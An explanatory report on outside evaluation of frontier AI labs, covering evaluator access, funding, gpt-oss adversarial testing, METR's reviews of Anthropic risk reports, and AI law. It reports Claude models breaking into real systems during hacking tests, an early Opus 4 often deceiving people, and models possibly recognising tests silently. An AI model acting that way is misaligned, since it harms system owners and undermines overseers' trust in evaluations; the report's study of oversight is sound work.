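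Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject individual members of the assessment teams. Some screening is reasonable, since the assessors will see valuable secrets. But a company that can reject people without explanation could keep out its best-informed critics. It would be fairer if OpenAI could reject people only for stated security reasons and the assessors could disclose how often it did.

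OpenAI replied that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, was not persuaded. He said that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

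The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't given anyone the access Altman pledged. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. The agreements still improve on earlier arrangements, because Apollo will see training records and intermediate versions of models, which METR did not have when it evaluated Sol.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with many contributors. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

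METR relies mainly on donations, though it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. It says it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it accepts free use of models from the companies it evaluates, in amounts it describes as significant. If a company stopped providing this, METR's work could become much more expensive.

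METR refuses companies' money, but critics still question its independence. Some, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's donors may also be unusually worried about AI, which could give it an incentive to report alarming findings, while its need for access gives it an incentive to report mild ones. These incentives may not cancel out, so readers need to know about both.

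In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) compare evaluators with financial auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it failed to act on signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie worry about other conflicts of interest. Some evaluators still own shares in AI companies where they used to work, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

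One proposal is for AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them so that none became too close to one company. If each company contributed 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, the largest would pay about $10–50 million each. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, so a shared fund needn't cost a company more than it is already willing to spend, and its main concession would be giving up the right to choose its assessors.

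The Enron comparison is a good warning about Accenture's other business with Anthropic, and about any evaluator that also sells help with training. It is less useful for judging payment alone. Companies in other industries usually pay their own financial auditors, and the system works tolerably well because the law requires audits and detailed rules govern how they are done. AI evaluation has had neither. A shared fund would remove the direct payment, but it couldn't make a company give evaluators access or answer their questions.

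MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2028, the Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. These developers will no longer be able to avoid an audit by refusing to invite anyone. But because they will commission the audits themselves, they may still be able to favour auditors who cause little trouble.

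Evaluators also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. MINT Research describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. This protection is especially useful when governments test models for hacking or weapons knowledge, because the questions may be dangerous to share.

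## When do outside findings change what a company does?

Outside findings usually change what a company writes about a model or how it tests one, and occasionally change a safeguard. There seems to be no public case of an outside evaluator stopping a release that a company had already decided on. The clearest case of an outside finding leading to users losing access to a model is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which happened because a government intervened.

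### From a finding to a change

A finding leads to a change only if the company learns of it, accepts it, can fix the problem and has a reason to do so.

Companies sometimes discover a problem while preparing to share data with outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases where Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

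Evaluators are unlikely to find a problem outside the area they agreed to examine. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports covered misaligned models and automated research, not weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month lapse in its safeguards against biological weapons.

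A company that learns of a finding it dislikes can often still make a reasonable objection to it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for audits to be clear-cut. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

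Even a company that accepts a finding may not know what to do about it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warned that auditors would probably be able to say that a system was unsafe but not how to fix it. Managers also have a reason to put off a fix that would delay a launch or make the product worse.

Suppose a company has a 90% chance of learning about a problem, a 70% chance of accepting the finding if it does, an 80% chance of then being able to fix the problem, and a 50% chance of choosing to if it can. With these invented figures, the problem gets fixed about 25% of the time. If the company always learned of the problem, that would rise only to 28%. If it were instead 80% likely to fix what it could, that would rise to about 40%. In a case like this, better tests would help much less than a stronger reason to act.

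### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so OpenAI tested before the release whether an attacker could train the model to be dangerous. It rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and trained versions of it on biology or hacking.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise these experiments. It wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, on how to get the model to perform better or which tests to add. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

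| Subject of METR's recommendations | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That makes eight, though OpenAI counted nine. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the other partly addressed.

Several of them concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the result on this one test could largely decide whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous. OpenAI fixed faults in the test that had inflated scores and reran the models. It also trained the adversarial version on procedures containing deliberate mistakes, and built a similar test from procedures that had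 never been online. These improvements made it harder for a weak experiment to produce a reassuring result.

The three reviewers gave OpenAI 22 recommendations, and it acted on 11. It rejected three that reviewers had marked as urgent. It published its reasons but did not say who had made those three recommendations.

One of the three suggestions OpenAI refused was to let the model make many attempts at each task in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little gain from doing it in all of them. This refusal is the least convincing of the three, because trying it in every test would have shown whether OpenAI was right.

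Another suggestion was to stop using ProtocolQA to judge danger, since it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured the same skill. The third was to estimate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little about malicious ones. Both replies are reasonable.

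METR had less success when it asked what result would count as dangerous. OpenAI first said it decided through "a holistic process". After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them. The reviewers could improve the measurement without being able to check what result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI also made METR's influence harder to trace. METR had compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version, but OpenAI asked it to remove the reference to the draft because drafts were confidential. Such comparisons are some of the best evidence of whether a reviewer changed anything.

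OpenAI concluded that even the maliciously trained versions fell short of its "High" danger level, and released the model. It also argued that other open models were already about as capable in biology.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports give a longer record because METR has reviewed several of them and sometimes repeated an objection. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety framework might impose later.

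METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion, but METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. As both sides revised their drafts, METR's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor, though some of the remaining ones were new.

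METR also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning, and was encouraged that the company had suggested steps toward this. But a technical error later exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system, which suggests that Anthropic had accepted the advice but did not have good enough processes to follow it reliably.

Another of METR's significant objections was that Anthropic might be underestimating evaluation awareness, because Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without writing down that it recognised them. In March 2026 METR raised much the same problem about Claude Opus 4.6 and called it the main disagreement. Anthropic has since measured evaluation awareness in more detail, but METR's reviews can't be the only reason, because Anthropic was already studying the subject in Sonnet 4.5 before METR published the first one.

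The March review came too late to affect the release, since Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model hadn't been in public use without a major incident. The January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but it happened during testing, not public use, so METR's statement was accurate. Still, the break-in shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months, which makes a few weeks without a known incident weaker evidence than it seems.

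### A survey of 16 employees

METR made its sharpest criticism of the evidence in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had reached the top scores on most of its tests for this risk, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. The survey also included a statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a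 danger level, and a reference to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants gave more worrying answers at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

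Correcting that sentence would have left the survey as weak as before. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. It recommended a larger survey, more neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also said Anthropic should consider the risk from AI that greatly speeds up research while people still choose the direction of that research.

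Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August with an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to how outsiders review such reports. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". These changes fit METR's criticisms, but Anthropic had other reasons to make them, mainly that its models had become much more capable since February.

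METR reviewed the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

### A disputed threshold

The most important disagreement is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Accepting that it has crossed the threshold could therefore be expensive.

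Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

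METR then spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

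If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is just below the threshold, but the true figure could be well above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already.

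Anthropic accepted much of the analysis. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where the company stood against its safety framework, along with new safety and security measures. But days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic could not be confident about this given METR's report. Anthropic can reply that METR's main estimate involved a different internal model, but thezvi considers the two reasonably close.

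The public can't easily judge who is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His argument is serious, because faster competitors would increase the risk METR was measuring. The redactions also weaken informed public criticism, which is one of the main pressures on a company to act.

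### What outsiders have changed

| What changed | A clear case | Who prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document | Anthropic revised its account of training pressure on Claude's reasoning | METR |
| A test | OpenAI added a test of laboratory troubleshooting | The gpt-oss reviewers |
| A safeguard | Anthropic made Fable 5's hacking classifier stricter | Amazon researchers, then the US government |
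| Availability | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks | Amazon researchers, then the US government |

The changes to documents and tests cost the companies little, but the Fable 5 suspension was expensive and Anthropic opposed it. Outsiders have probably prompted other changes to safeguards, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses in internal monitoring that the companies had strong reasons to fix. However, companies seldom describe such fixes in public.

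An evaluator probably came closest to stopping a release in 2025. Anthropic disclosed in its Claude 4 system card that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. But Anthropic was still training the model when Apollo tested it, and released a later version after largely fixing the problem, by its own account.

OpenAI says outside assessments help it decide on releases. Its 2025 account of them describes changes to its tests, but doesn't name a release that an assessment stopped. Companies may sometimes delay a launch on an outsider's advice without announcing it. In the known cases where a company held a model back, such as Mythos Preview, it relied mainly on its own tests.

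### Apollo's argument for legal authority

In 2023, companies were free to ignore auditors' recommendations, and Apollo Research argued that those recommendations needed regulatory authority behind them. Apollo saw plenty of goodwill towards audits but didn't expect it to last, because more capable models would be more profitable to release and more dangerous. It also warned that if companies could choose their auditors, auditors would compete to be cheap and lenient. Apollo therefore wanted regulators to choose the auditors, and wanted certain test results to trigger specific actions.

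The record since then mostly supports Apollo. Companies accepted corrections to their reports and experiments but kept control of the most important decisions. When the US government acted on the Amazon researchers' finding, Anthropic immediately withdrew Fable 5.

The same case also shows the danger of giving a finding legal force before anyone has agreed how to judge it. If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic argued, the order imposed a heavy burden for little gain in safety. Apollo itself admitted that behavioural tests couldn't prove that a model lacked a dangerous ability. A law requiring models to pass such tests might stop some dangerous releases, but it could also give companies an official excuse for releasing other dangerous models.

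Apollo also stands to gain from this argument, since it sells or otherwise depends on the kind of work a law would require. That is a reason to check its reasoning, but not to dismiss it.

### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving outside findings legal weight. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent evaluators test these models. They can skip independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

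The company still chooses the evaluators, and their findings don't bind it. But signatories have to include any available evaluators' reports in what they send to the EU's AI Office, so an evaluator's warning could reach a regulator with the power to act on it. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

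California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside assessors and to report how far such assessors were involved with each new frontier model. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before they passed the bill. A developer could probably comply by stating truthfully that nobody outside the company had examined a model.

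The audits that Illinois will require cover only compliance. An auditor may find that a company broke its own safety framework, but may have nothing to object to if the framework permits a dangerous release.

The FRONTIER Act is a proposed federal law, and thezvi describes a leaked Anthropic draft as a variation on it that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. If Calvin is right, such a law could make outside findings less likely to change what a company does.

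The White House accord of September 2026 is only voluntary, and it doesn't give evaluators any way to make companies act on their results.

### The case for voluntary arrangements

Supporters argue that voluntary arrangements adapt faster than laws and secure more cooperation. In the gpt-oss review, for example, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods rather than repeat its experiments, because it says few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and expertise to repeat them. A law that required evaluators to run their own tests might have produced a worse check.

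Tests also go out of date quickly. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's tests for automated research, so a law that named those tests a year earlier would already have been useless. Cotra's point about immature methods is another reason not to write specific tests into law, since legislators can't sensibly require companies to meet a standard that nobody knows how to write.

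Cooperation has grown without much legal pressure. For the 2025 pilot, METR managed to interview one Anthropic employee. A year later, it had 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews in May and October 2026, but for the November assessment it could only redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. If Anthropic had faced fines, it might have let its lawyers answer METR's questions, and the lawyers might never have volunteered that training had put more pressure on Claude's reasoning than Anthropic first thought.

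These are good reasons not to write detailed test procedures into law, but weaker reasons to let companies decide alone what to do with the results. Voluntary cooperation has worked best when METR agreed with the company's main conclusion, and nobody knows whether it would continue after a finding that stopped an important release.

Without specifying which tests to run, a law could require a company to answer every serious finding in writing before a release, saying what it had changed or why it had refused. OpenAI did much of this voluntarily for gpt-oss. The law could also give a regulator access to the evidence that companies redact from public reports. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors would then be much weaker, provided the regulator could keep that evidence confidential.
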